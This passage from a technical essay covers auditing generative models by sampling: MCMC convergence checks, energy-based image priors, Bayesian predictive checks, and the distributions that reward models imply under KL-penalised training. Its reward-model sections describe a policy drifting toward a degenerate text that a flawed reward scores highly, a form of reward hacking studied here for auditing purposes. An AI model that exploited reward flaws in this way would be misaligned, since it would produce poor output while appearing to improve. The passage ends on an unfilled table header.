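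R̂ can miss a failure if it is computed for the wrong quantity. In the Ising model, an image that is 96% black has the same energy as its negative. Above the transition, two chains that start from all black and all white will soon have similar energies, giving an R̂ near 1, even though on a large grid neither will switch colour in any practical time. Computing R̂ for the share of black pixels would reveal the problem, but only if the chains had started from different colours. It is therefore best to compute R̂ for each feature that the audit measures, as well as for the energy.

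### Realistic images from chains that stop early

A sampler can hide an energy-based model's faults. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained such models with a deliberately inadequate sampler, which started from noise at every training update and took up to 100 Langevin steps. They adjusted the network as if the results were fair samples. After training, 100 steps turned noise into realistic faces and bedrooms.

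Nijkamp and colleagues call this "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". Training ends when the generated images match the photographs in certain average features, as in the maximum-entropy method of Zhu and colleagues. But here the 100-step procedure generates the images, so it meets this condition and the Gibbs distribution generally does not. Nijkamp and colleagues therefore keep the procedure as their model and discard the energy function.

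They also varied the number of steps used in training. The table gives some of their results. Image quality is measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features of generated and real images. Better images have a lower FID.

| Langevin steps | FID | Average size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 213 | 7.78 |
| 25 | 92 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 64 | 0.49 |

The number of steps rises twentyfold, but the number of steps times the gradient changes little, from 39 to 44 to 49. If the step size was the same throughout, the network had learned an energy just steep enough to turn noise into an image in the steps allowed. Training did not determine what would happen after those steps.

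In the companion paper on the anatomy of these models, Nijkamp and colleagues ran the chains for longer. In every earlier model they knew of, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic, with much lower energy than real photographs. The problem had not shown up during training, because the average energies of real and generated images can stay nearly equal whether or not the chains converge. Earlier researchers had presented short-run images as approximate samples from the model and seem not to have noticed the difference.

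Nijkamp and colleagues then trained a model on flower photographs, and the images it generated stayed realistic in long runs. During training, they continued each chain from its previous image instead of restarting it, used 500 steps per update, and tuned the noise to balance the gradient. They started the long test chains from real photographs, and such chains seldom move from one kind of image to another. The result therefore shows that the model preserves realistic images, but not that it generates each kind in the right proportion.

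Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *EBM Life Cycle*, report that energy-based models almost always produce unrealistic images when sampled for long enough. They trained separate models for chains of about 20 to 200 steps, 1,000 to 3,000 steps, and 50,000 or more. For the middle group, they replaced 5% of the chains after each run of about 100 steps, so a chain lasted 2,000 steps on average. These models kept images reasonably realistic for about that long but eventually produced defective ones, so a check that stopped after 1,000 steps would have missed the problem. Only the models trained for the longest chains maintained image quality throughout.

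### When the conditionals do not fit together

All these checks assume that there is one correct distribution to compare the samples with. But a language model's answers about each variable given the others may not be consistent with any single joint distribution. The same problem can arise when conditional probabilities are chosen separately for each pixel.

Suppose that A and B can each be yes or no. When a model is given B, its answer for A matches B 90% of the time, but when it is given A, its answer for B is the opposite of A 90% of the time. No joint distribution has both properties, but a Gibbs sampler still runs. If it picks the variable to update at random, A and B agree 50% of the time. If it always updates A and then B, they agree 10% of the time after each full round. Both chains converge, and R̂ would be close to 1 for either.

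Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, use this kind of chain deliberately. To generate a description of a cat, for example, they have the language model fill in its age, breed, coat and hours of sleep. They then repeatedly pick one of these variables, list the others in random order, and have the model generate a new value for it. If every value always has some chance of being drawn, the chain converges to a single distribution. In general, that distribution's conditionals are not the model's own, and the distribution also differs from the one obtained by having the model generate all the variables once in random order. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the order of the variables does not affect the model's probabilities.

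Choi and colleagues argue that the chain gives better access to the model's knowledge. In their main test, the model labels 64 proposed answers to questions as true or false, either in a single pass or by repeatedly revising one label at a time based on the others.

| Model and questions | Single pass, random order | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 72.0% correct | 74.4% |
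| OLMo 3 32B, TruthfulQA | 70.6% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 79.2% | 88.8% |
| OLMo 3 32B, school mathematics | 80.3% | 86.9% |

The higher accuracy is a good reason to use the chain for answering questions. It is weaker evidence that the chain's distribution is the model's real prior, because a prior can perform well on a task and still have the wrong statistics, as the image priors did. Choi and colleagues also chose how many early samples to discard by rule of thumb, without computing R̂, so they did not establish how close the chains had come to their limiting distribution.

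## Which features of the samples should be compared, and how large a mismatch matters?

Once a sampler has converged, its samples represent the model fairly, but we still have to choose what to measure in them. Statisticians have studied this choice through predictive checks, which compare data simulated from a statistical model with real data or with expert knowledge.

### Simulating before and after seeing the data

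A Bayesian model combines a prior p(θ) for its unknown parameters θ with a distribution p(y|θ) for the data y. Viewed as a function of θ, p(y|θ) is the likelihood. Together they imply a distribution over data sets,

p(y) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ) dθ,

known as the prior predictive distribution. To sample from it, one draws θ from the prior and then draws y given θ. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, uses this distribution to criticise a model and the posterior distribution of θ to estimate its parameters.

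*Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) describes an overall check that finds the share of simulated data sets that are less probable than the real one. A very small share counts against the model. For a Gibbs distribution, this is the share of samples with higher energy than the real image, so computing it doesn't require Z. But the check can miss obvious faults. In the row of pixels with b = 2.20, an all-black row is more probable than nearly every sample, so it would pass easily, even though the model almost never generates such a row.

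Bailey and Box consider it more useful to check particular functions of the data. In their example, the prior puts the mean of the measurements near 2, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and their variance near 1/3. Ten real measurements have a mean of 4.20 and a variance of 0.60. Neither result counts against the prior, because the mean is about one standard deviation from its predicted value and a variance 1.8 times the expected one is common with so few measurements.

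The posterior predictive check, which Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, defined formally, fits the model to the data first. One draws θ from the posterior and then simulates a replicated data set, y_rep. As Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, explain, one then picks a test statistic T, such as the largest value in the data, and computes the tail probability

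P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y).

The predictive p-value is the share of replicated data sets in which the test statistic T is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 or 1 indicates a misfit.

Checks made before and after fitting can disagree. Gelman, Meng and Stern imagine 100 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, with a uniform prior on the mean over a huge range, say from −100,000 to 100,000. The observed mean is 5.1, and the largest absolute value is 8.1. After fitting, 15% of replicated data sets have a larger maximum, so the data look unremarkable. Before fitting, nearly all simulated data sets have a maximum in the thousands, so the probability of exceeding 8.1 is close to 1 and the data look extreme.

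Gelman, Meng and Stern explain that the posterior check treats the prior as an outdated first guess, while the prior check treats it as the true distribution of a population. The claim that an image prior captures the statistics of photographs is about a population, so a simulation audit should use the prior check, which is stricter. However, the potentials of a fitted prior were estimated from photographs, which creates a problem familiar from posterior checks.

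### Features that the fit has already matched

A posterior check uses the data twice, to fit the model and to test it. If a normal model has an unknown mean with a flat prior, the replicated means centre on the observed mean. The tail probability for the mean is then 50% whatever the data are, so it can't reveal a misfit.

Suppose a real row of 1,000 pixels consists of 100 runs, each 10 pixels long. Neighbours agree about 90% of the time, so the fit gives b = 2.20, and samples have the right number of colour changes. But about one run in ten in these samples is a single pixel, while the real row has no single-pixel runs. Only about one sample in 10,000 has none. The number of colour changes had to match because it was used to fit b, but nothing in the fit forced the number of single-pixel runs to match.

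For this reason, Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, recommend statistics unrelated to the model's parameters. They predicted air pollution at 2,980 ground monitors from satellite readings, using three models with normally distributed errors. A normal distribution has no parameter for skewness, so they checked the skewness of the simulated measurements. The model with a single straight line failed badly, the one with separate lines for the World Health Organization's regions did tolerably, and the one with separate lines for regions found by clustering did best. However, the clusters came from the same ground measurements, which gave the third model some advantage in the check.

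Testing on new data guards against overfitting to the training set, but it does not solve this problem by itself. A prior with the right rate of agreement between neighbours on one set of photographs will probably have the right rate on another. Comparing a new feature can show that the model has the wrong form, as the size of regions did in Zhu and Mumford's speckled sample.

Fitted features are still worth checking. If the samples do not match a feature that the learning method was supposed to match, either the learning or the sampling has gone wrong. The fit usually matches only a feature's average, so its spread from sample to sample is also worth checking, as with the networks that averaged 10% of possible links although none had close to 10%. Once a modeller refits to correct a feature, it becomes a fitted feature too, so it is sensible to hold some features back until the end.

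Many unfitted features could be compared. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) gives no general rule for choosing among them but recommends "severe tests", checks that the model would probably fail if it gave misleading answers to the questions that matter most. Another option is to train a classifier to find differences. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a survey, describes a test that mixes real and generated images, trains a classifier on half of them to tell the two kinds apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. With 1,000 test images, guessing would give 50% accuracy on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so 55% would be good evidence of a difference. The classifier may be relying on something trivial, such as how a program rounded the pixel values, so one still has to find out what it detected.

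The choice of graph can also hide a mismatch. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, warn that common graphs mislead when their assumptions do not suit the data. For instance, if exactly zero makes up 90% of the brightness differences in a set of images, a smoothed curve will show a narrow peak much like the one for photographs. Counting the exact zeros would reveal the difference.

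### Priors that look harmless one parameter at a time

Simulation is especially useful when nobody has direct opinions about the parameters. Statisticians often model a probability p through its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because the log-odds can take any value. A normal prior on the log-odds with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 amounts to a strong belief that the event almost always or almost never happens, though its wide range may make it seem cautious. It puts about 65% of its mass on log-odds more than 4.6 from zero, where p is below 1% or above 99%. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that share falls to about 0.2%.

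Combining parameters can bring the problem back. If the log-odds are a sum of ten independent terms, each with a standard deviation of 1.5, the sum has a standard deviation of 4.7, and a third of the prior mass for p is again below 1% or above 99%. Each term looks reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when p is simulated.

Gabry and colleagues found a similar fault in their pollution model, which relates the logarithm of the ground measurement to the logarithm of the satellite reading. A common "vague" prior gives the slope a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. At a satellite reading of 20 micrograms per cubic metre, whose logarithm is about 3, a slope of 10 implies exp(30) micrograms, or about ten tonnes, of dust per cubic metre. They replaced this prior with one that has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Simulations from the new prior still occasionally exceeded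 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre. They accepted this because, in their view, a prior for unknown parameters should cover extreme but plausible data sets and need not generate data that look just like the real ones.

A neural network has too many weights to judge one by one. Bayesian neural networks usually give each weight an independent normal prior with mean zero, and every draw of the weights defines a function from images to class probabilities. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew such functions for a ten-class image classifier. A typical draw assigned nearly all the training images to the same one or few classes, and another draw favoured different ones. The average over many draws favours no class, although a typical draw does, as with the colours in the Ising model above its transition.

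A simpler network shows how this can happen. Suppose that it is very wide, has no bias terms and sets negative signals to zero at each layer. If the signals from two images form an angle t at one layer, the cosine of their angle at the next layer is

[sin t + (π − t) cos t] / π.

For two unrelated images, the angle t starts at 90 degrees, so its cosine starts at 0. The cosine rises to 0.32 after one layer and about 0.95 after twenty. Over random draws of the final weights, this cosine is the correlation between a class's scores on the two images. In a deep network, a class that scores highly on one image therefore tends to score highly on every image.

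Researchers disagree about how much this prior harms predictions after training. Wenzel and colleagues found that averaging over the posterior gave worse predictions than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Sharpening the posterior with a temperature well below 1 improved the predictions considerably, and they suggested a bad prior as one possible reason for this effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) links the effect strongly to the prior, but also shows that selecting clearly labelled images or training on altered copies of images can each produce it alone. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes the effect largely to the altered copies and finds no strong evidence that standard normal priors are particularly bad. A prior whose samples look absurd may therefore do little harm when there is enough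 data.

### Can a prior be judged without its likelihood?

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, argue that the practical effect of a prior depends on the accompanying data and measurement model. In one of their examples, an experiment with 75 trials, the prior's effect depends greatly on whether 40 or all 75 succeed. The two log-odds priors give the following estimates (posterior medians) of the success probability in this experiment.

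| Standard deviation of the log-odds | Prior mass below 1% or above 99% | Estimate after 40 successes | Estimate after 75 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 53.3% | 99.996% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 53.3% | 98.0% |

After 40 successes, the choice of prior makes no visible difference. After 75, the wider prior implies about one failure in 24,000 trials, while the narrower prior implies about one in 50. Simulating from the wider prior reveals the fault in advance, but whether the fault matters depends on the data.

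Their main example is a survey of about 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more daughters than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior on the true difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents have more daughters. But the proportion of girls at birth is very stable across populations, and known differences between groups are about half a point or less. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 points reduces the estimate from 8 points to 0.007. With the same sample, a uniform prior would have been fine for estimating a true difference of 5 points or more.

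Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt contrast their position with a "maximalist" one, in which the prior should ideally represent everything known before the measurement, and its holder should be willing to bet on it. Such a prior can be wrong about the world whatever instrument somebody later uses. Besag took a position closer to theirs when he designed an image-analysis method that did not depend on the large-scale properties of his prior.

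The disagreement affects simulation less than one might expect. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt themselves recommend simulating, and their guiding question is "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" They want to simulate the measurement too, so that one examines possible data sets and not just parameters. This can also expose faults in the likelihood. *Against Arianism 3* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a model of an experiment in which people who had drunk different amounts of alcohol pumped up a balloon. Tighter priors lowered the average simulated number of pumps to a sensible 10 but barely changed the conclusions about drunkenness. A closer look showed that the model did not generate the experiment's data at all, because it did not account for the balloon sometimes popping.

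For a prior meant for a single experiment, their argument is convincing, because a fault that any realistic data would correct is hardly worth repairing. But a general-purpose image prior has no single likelihood, so its makers can't know which faults their users' data will correct. They therefore have good reason to examine the samples alone.

### When a detectable mismatch is too small to matter

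With enough samples, one can detect almost any mismatch. The histogram of pixel differences in samples from Schmidt and colleagues' relearned pairwise prior had a KL divergence of 0.006 from the histogram for photographs. With 1,000 independent pixel differences drawn from the prior's samples, the expected log-likelihood ratio between the two histograms is 6, or odds of about 400 to 1. Yet a divergence this small means that the frequency of a typical pixel difference differs by only about 11% between the samples and the photographs. A tail probability would be evidence that the mismatch is real, but it wouldn't measure its size.

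Gelman, Meng and Stern therefore use tail probabilities to describe a misfit and apply no fixed threshold. When they fitted a single-class model to data on the temperament of 93 infants, two versions of the same check gave tail probabilities of 2.4% and 5.8%. They did not mind that these fall on either side of the conventional 5%, because they assume that practically every model is wrong and want to know where it fits badly. They also see no need to adjust for checking many features. This is reasonable for listing faults, but chance alone can produce several small tail probabilities among 100 features, which matters if the worst one is used to reject a model.

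Whether a misfit matters depends on what the model is used for. Gelman, Meng and Stern cite models for estimating a population's total from a random sample. Some models that looked reasonable reproduced the sample total poorly and gave bad estimates of the population total, but could estimate the population median very well. A modeller interested in the median could keep such a model, but Gelman, Meng and Stern add that one should report its known defects, because the next user may want the total.

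To interpret a divergence between samples and photographs, it also helps to compute the same divergence between two halves of the photographs. If the two values are similar, the mismatch is no larger than the variation within the collection. A mismatch a hundred times as large needs an explanation, even if its consequences are not yet clear.

### Good samples from a poor model

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that good samples, high likelihood and success at a task can each occur without the others. Suppose a good image model p generates only 1% of the images and random noise generates the other 99%. The mixture gives each image x a probability of at least 0.01p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, lower than p's. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, that is at most 0.0015 nats per value. Hardly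 anyone would notice this difference in a likelihood score, even though 99 out of 100 samples are noise.

Copying can hide a poor model in a similar way. If a program picks a training photograph 99% of the time and samples from an ordinary model the rest of the time, nearly all its samples look perfect and its log-likelihood is at most 4.6 nats below that of the ordinary model. Checking a few dozen samples and the likelihood would reveal nothing wrong. Theis and colleagues conclude that one should evaluate a model directly for its intended use. The denoising results for image priors are another example, since priors that scored well generated poor samples.

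### Counting duplicates

Copying training images is one way a model can generate far fewer different images than it should. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, propose a test for this based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a model generates N images with equal probability, the chance that s samples contain no duplicate is about exp(−s²/(2N)), so duplicates become likely once s is a little above √N. If batches of s samples often contain duplicates, the model probably generates only about s² different images.

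Arora and Zhang designed the test for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) gives results for two GANs trained on 200,000 faces. The estimated number of different images was 0.8 times the size of the training set for one model and 5 times for the other. By the s² rule, duplicates would then appear in batches of about 400 and 1,000 images, respectively. A viewer looking at even 400 images one after another could easily miss the repetition, because that is far too many to compare from memory.

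The test can give a misleading estimate of the number of different images if their probabilities are very unequal. Arora and Zhang describe a model that produces one particular image 10% of the time and an enormous variety otherwise. Twenty samples from it would have about a 61% chance of containing a duplicate, which would suggest that the model can produce only a few hundred different images. They reply that such concentration is itself a fault. The expected number of duplicate pairs in s samples is s(s−1)/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities, so the test measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not how many images are possible.

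Passing the test does not show that the model generates every kind of image. A model of animals that never generates a cat could still produce billions of different dogs. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) separates two quantities that single scores combine. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real images that the model can generate. The model without cats could have perfect precision but low recall, while a model that covers all animals but often blurs them would have low precision despite its high recall.

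### What no occurrences in 3,000 samples rules out

Some features matter even if they are very rare. If an event has probability p in each independent sample, the chance of not seeing it in n samples is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p reasonably compatible with never seeing the event, about 3/n. After 3,000 samples without the event, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 0.1%.

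That bound may be too high for the intended use. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that the event won't appear in 3,000 samples, but a program that generates a million images will produce it about 100 times. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million samples. The bound also requires independent samples. If 3,000 successive images from a chain carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, it rises to about 3%.

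Methods that steer a sampler towards the event, such as those of Zhao and colleagues, can find an example much sooner. Estimating how often the unaltered model produces the event then requires weighting the samples to undo the steering. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because the event may be extremely rare or the search may have steered in the wrong direction.

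## What distribution does a reward model imply?

A reward model gives each text a score but, unlike a language model, can't generate text. Developers train it on human judgements and then adjust a language model to write responses that score highly. The scores imply a distribution over responses only when combined with a starting model and a temperature. In that distribution, a response that the starting model almost never writes can have most of the probability if its score is high enough.

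### From pairwise preferences to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model, with an added layer that outputs a single number, r(y), for a response y to that prompt. A popular assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is

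1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))).

The difference between two responses' rewards is therefore the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 6 gives 99.8%. Training fits r to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them.

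These differences do not determine how often each response should occur. One could make the probability of y proportional to exp(r(y)), but this would treat all strings of tokens as equally likely before scoring. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Even if 10^200 of them were readable, their rewards would have to be about 620 higher than those of random strings for readable text to make up half the samples. Comparisons between readable responses provide no information about random strings, so there is no reason to expect such a gap.

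A reference policy supplies the missing information. A policy is a distribution over responses to a prompt, and the reference policy, written ref(y), is the one that reward-based training starts from.

### The tilted distribution

Developers usually train a policy π to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − T × KL(π, ref).

Here KL(π, ref) is the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y)), and the temperature T sets the strength of the penalty. It is a different setting from the temperature at which a program samples tokens. Putting both terms under one sum gives

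J(π) = −T Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (ref(y) exp(r(y)/T))].

Let Z be the sum of the denominator over all responses, and define

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/T) / Z.

Then

J(π) = T log Z − T × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. This tilted distribution is a Gibbs distribution with energy −log ref(y) − r(y)/T. The maximum-entropy argument for image priors gives the same form with a uniform reference. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change π*, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving T. Rafailov and colleagues write T as β, whereas Zhao and colleagues use β for 1/T.

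At T = 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the reference odds between two responses by the odds that people prefer one to the other. At lower temperatures, it first raises the preference odds to the power 1/T. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, the preference odds are 2.7 to 1, and at T = 0.1 those odds become about 22,000 to 1.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a reference policy can give only three answers to a question: a plain one, a padded one and a degenerate one that the reward model wrongly scores very highly.

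| | Plain | Padded | Degenerate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 8 | |
| Reference policy | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| Tilted, T = 2 | 57% | 40% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| Tilted, T = 1 | 27% | 31% | 42% | 4.3 |
| Tilted, T = 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 8.0 |

At T = 1, the three weights are 0.70 × exp(1) = 1.90, 0.299 × exp(2) = 2.21 and 0.001 × exp(8) = 2.98. They add up to 7.09, so the degenerate text has a probability of 2.98/7.09, or 42%. Its reward is 6 higher than the padded answer's, which multiplies its odds against that answer by exp(6), or about 400.

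Halving T from 2 to 1 raises the degenerate text's share of the distribution from 2.7% to 42%, and halving T again leaves almost no other text. The average reward rises throughout, so someone who watched only the average would see steady improvement. A set of 100 draws from the reference policy would have only a 9.5% chance of including the degenerate text.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence. They introduce an event, called optimality, whose probability given y is exp(r(y)). This requires rewards to be at most zero, which subtracting a constant can ensure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y given optimality is ref(y) exp(r(y))/Z, which is the tilted distribution at T = 1. For example, if r(y) is the log-probability that text y is inoffensive,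 the tilted distribution is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

In the example of three answers, subtracting 8 makes the rewards −7, −6 and 0. The event then has a probability of 0.09% given the plain answer, 0.25% given the padded one and 100% given the degenerate text. If we drew answers from the reference policy and kept each with these probabilities, we would keep about one in 420, and 42% of those kept would be degenerate.

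The mathematics is exact, but calling the reward "evidence" is partly a metaphor. A reward trained on preferences gives the log-odds of choices between pairs, and nobody has defined an event whose log-probability it measures. The reward's weight also depends on T. At T = 0.1, the reward counts as much as ten independent observations, each as strong as the reward at T = 1.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty is necessary. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which maximising reward made outputs less fluent and less varied. MAP estimates of images have a similar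 fault.

The Bayesian reading also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Samples can therefore be bad because the target is wrong or because training has not approximated it well.

### From a policy back to a reward

The formula for the tilted distribution also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = T log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + T log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect preferences between them. Any policy π is therefore the exact optimum for the implicit reward T log(π(y)/ref(y)). In the example at T = 1, the implicit rewards of the three answers are −0.96, 0.04 and 6.04. Adding log Z, which is 1.96, recovers the original rewards of 1, 2 and 8.

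In direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on recorded preferences, without a separate reward model or sampling from the policy during training. They prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function can be written as an implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Sampling afterwards is still important because the preference data may leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose the data compare only plain and padded answers. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy that generates the degenerate text 42% of the time can have the same loss as one that never generates it. In practice, how often the trained policy generates it depends on how the network generalises from the recorded pairs.

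Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a language model can have high preference accuracy and still fail to generate correct responses. They trained a model on pairs of proposed Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Only one route in each pair was valid. The model's implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the model generated no valid routes, even for networks from its training set.

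The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training, and a large relative increase can still leave the probability tiny. If the reference policy produces a valid route once in a billion attempts, a reward advantage of 5 at T = 1 raises the rate to only about once in seven million.

### Fitting a reward to recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to what people do instead of what they say they prefer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 numbers, f(route), such as the miles driven on interstates and the number of hard left turns. A route's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, θ·f(route), and its probability among routes with the same start and destination is

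P(route) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Z.

They chose the weights θ by maximum likelihood. The gradient is the average of f over the recorded routes minus its average over routes from the model. If drivers average 3 miles of interstate per trip and the model's routes average 2, the procedure raises the weight on interstate miles. It stops when all 22 averages match. Zhu and colleagues used the same rule to adjust the potentials of their image models until the histograms matched.

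Ziebart and colleagues point out that if the drivers' true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, matching these averages guarantees the same average reward as the drivers, whatever the true weights. The routes can still be unrealistic, just as the friendship networks could be unrealistic despite having the right average density.

The reference distribution here is uniform over routes, which makes it easy to overlook. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with one that chooses a road at each junction. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third, while the junction model gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each. So the same rewards can produce different distributions. On the taxi data, the junction model fitted less well, with an average log-probability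 per route of −7.91, compared with −6.85 for their model.

They also considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes, which saved time and limited loops. Without such a restriction, Z can be infinite even if every road has a cost. If a driver has three choices at each junction and each road segment costs less than ln 3, or 1.10, the number of routes grows with length faster than the probability of each route falls. The same comparison determines whether long borders spread across an Ising model. Sampling from the fitted weights without the restriction might therefore produce routes full of loops, even though the weights predicted taxi routes well.

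### What different audits would find

Developers usually check a reward model on pairs of responses held out from training. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward, with ties counting half.

Suppose that people prefer the padded answer to the plain one 73% of the time, as the rewards imply, but always reject the degenerate text. If the test pairs come from the reference policy, only about 5 in every 1,000 pairs of different answers include the degenerate text. Ranking all of these wrongly lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. Because people disagree about the other pairs, even a perfect reward model would score only about 73%, with a standard error of 1.4 points on 1,000 pairs. A test of that size would not reliably detect the half-point drop. This level of disagreement is realistic, since Korbak and colleagues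 cite two studies in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. If the degenerate text had a reward of 2.1 instead of 8, the ranking of every pair would stay the same and so would accuracy, but the text's share of the tilted distribution at T = 1 would be 0.2% instead of 42%.

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The degenerate text is selected whenever it appears among them, so the probability of selecting it is 1 − 0.999^n.

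| n | Degenerate text selected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 545 | 42% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% |

This is a good way to find high-scoring faults that are not too rare, but it does not show how common they are in the tilted distribution. Like accuracy, it depends only on the ranking, so a reward of 2.1 would give the same table. The method also produces a different mixture of ordinary answers. With n = 100, it almost never selects the plain answer, which makes up 27% of the tilted distribution at T = 1.

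Weighting the 100 draws by exp(r(y)/T) would account for the size of the rewards, but 100 draws are too few. At T = 1, the true share of the degenerate text is 42%, but no sample of 100 gives an estimate near that. The estimate is 0% if the text does not appear and about 88% if it appears once.

The most direct audit is to sample from the tilted distribution at the temperature that training will use. In the example, 20 draws would almost certainly include the degenerate text at T = 1 but would probably miss it at T = 2. An audit at one temperature therefore gives little assurance about a lower one. Developers also need to repeat the audit if they rescale the rewards without changing T.

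Drawing such samples can take a lot of computation when the texts are long. Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of reasoning steps if nothing scores the unfinished text. It grows much more slowly if partial texts can be scored with an error at each step of no more than about one divided by the number of steps. They also show that steering a single draft with an imperfect score cannot reproduce the target exactly without a correction, such as the Metropolis-Hastings step.

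### When training does not reach the optimum

One objection to this kind of audit is that people use a trained policy rather than the tilted distribution itself, and the two may be quite different. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that training still converges to the Bayesian answer under the implicit penalties common in practice, such as stopping once the policy is a set distance from the reference. It adds that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain why average reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference.

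The tilted distribution can still be relevant when training stops early. If an idealised training step multiplies the probability of each response by exp(0.1 × r(y)) and rescales the results, with no penalty, then the policy after k steps is exactly the tilted distribution with T = 10/k. In the example, the degenerate text has a share of 2.7% after 5 steps, 42% after 10 and 99.8% after 20. A developer who stopped after 5 steps would have little warning that 15 more would make nearly all of the output degenerate.

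Real training departs from this path because it relies on a limited number of samples, mostly from the policy itself. Suppose the degenerate text had a reference probability of one in a billion and a reward of 21.8. It would still make up 42% of the tilted distribution at T = 1, but training on a million samples would probably never produce it, unless updates from other responses made it more likely. The policy could then settle at 46% plain and 54% padded answers. Its divergence to the target would be only about 0.55 nats, even though it omits the target's most common response.

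Zhao and colleagues measured shortfalls of this kind in small language models. In their gap-filling test, the policy trained with PPO had a divergence of 19.4 nats from its samples to the target, which is the direction PPO is designed to minimise, and 14.1 nats in the other direction. A method that trained on exact samples from the target did better in both directions, with 13.3 and 4.9 nats.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* asks whether researchers should look for problems mainly in the target distribution rather than in the training that approximates it. Sampling from both the target distribution and the trained model helps show whether a problem comes from the target or the training.

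| Samples from the tilted distribution | Samples from the trained policy | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
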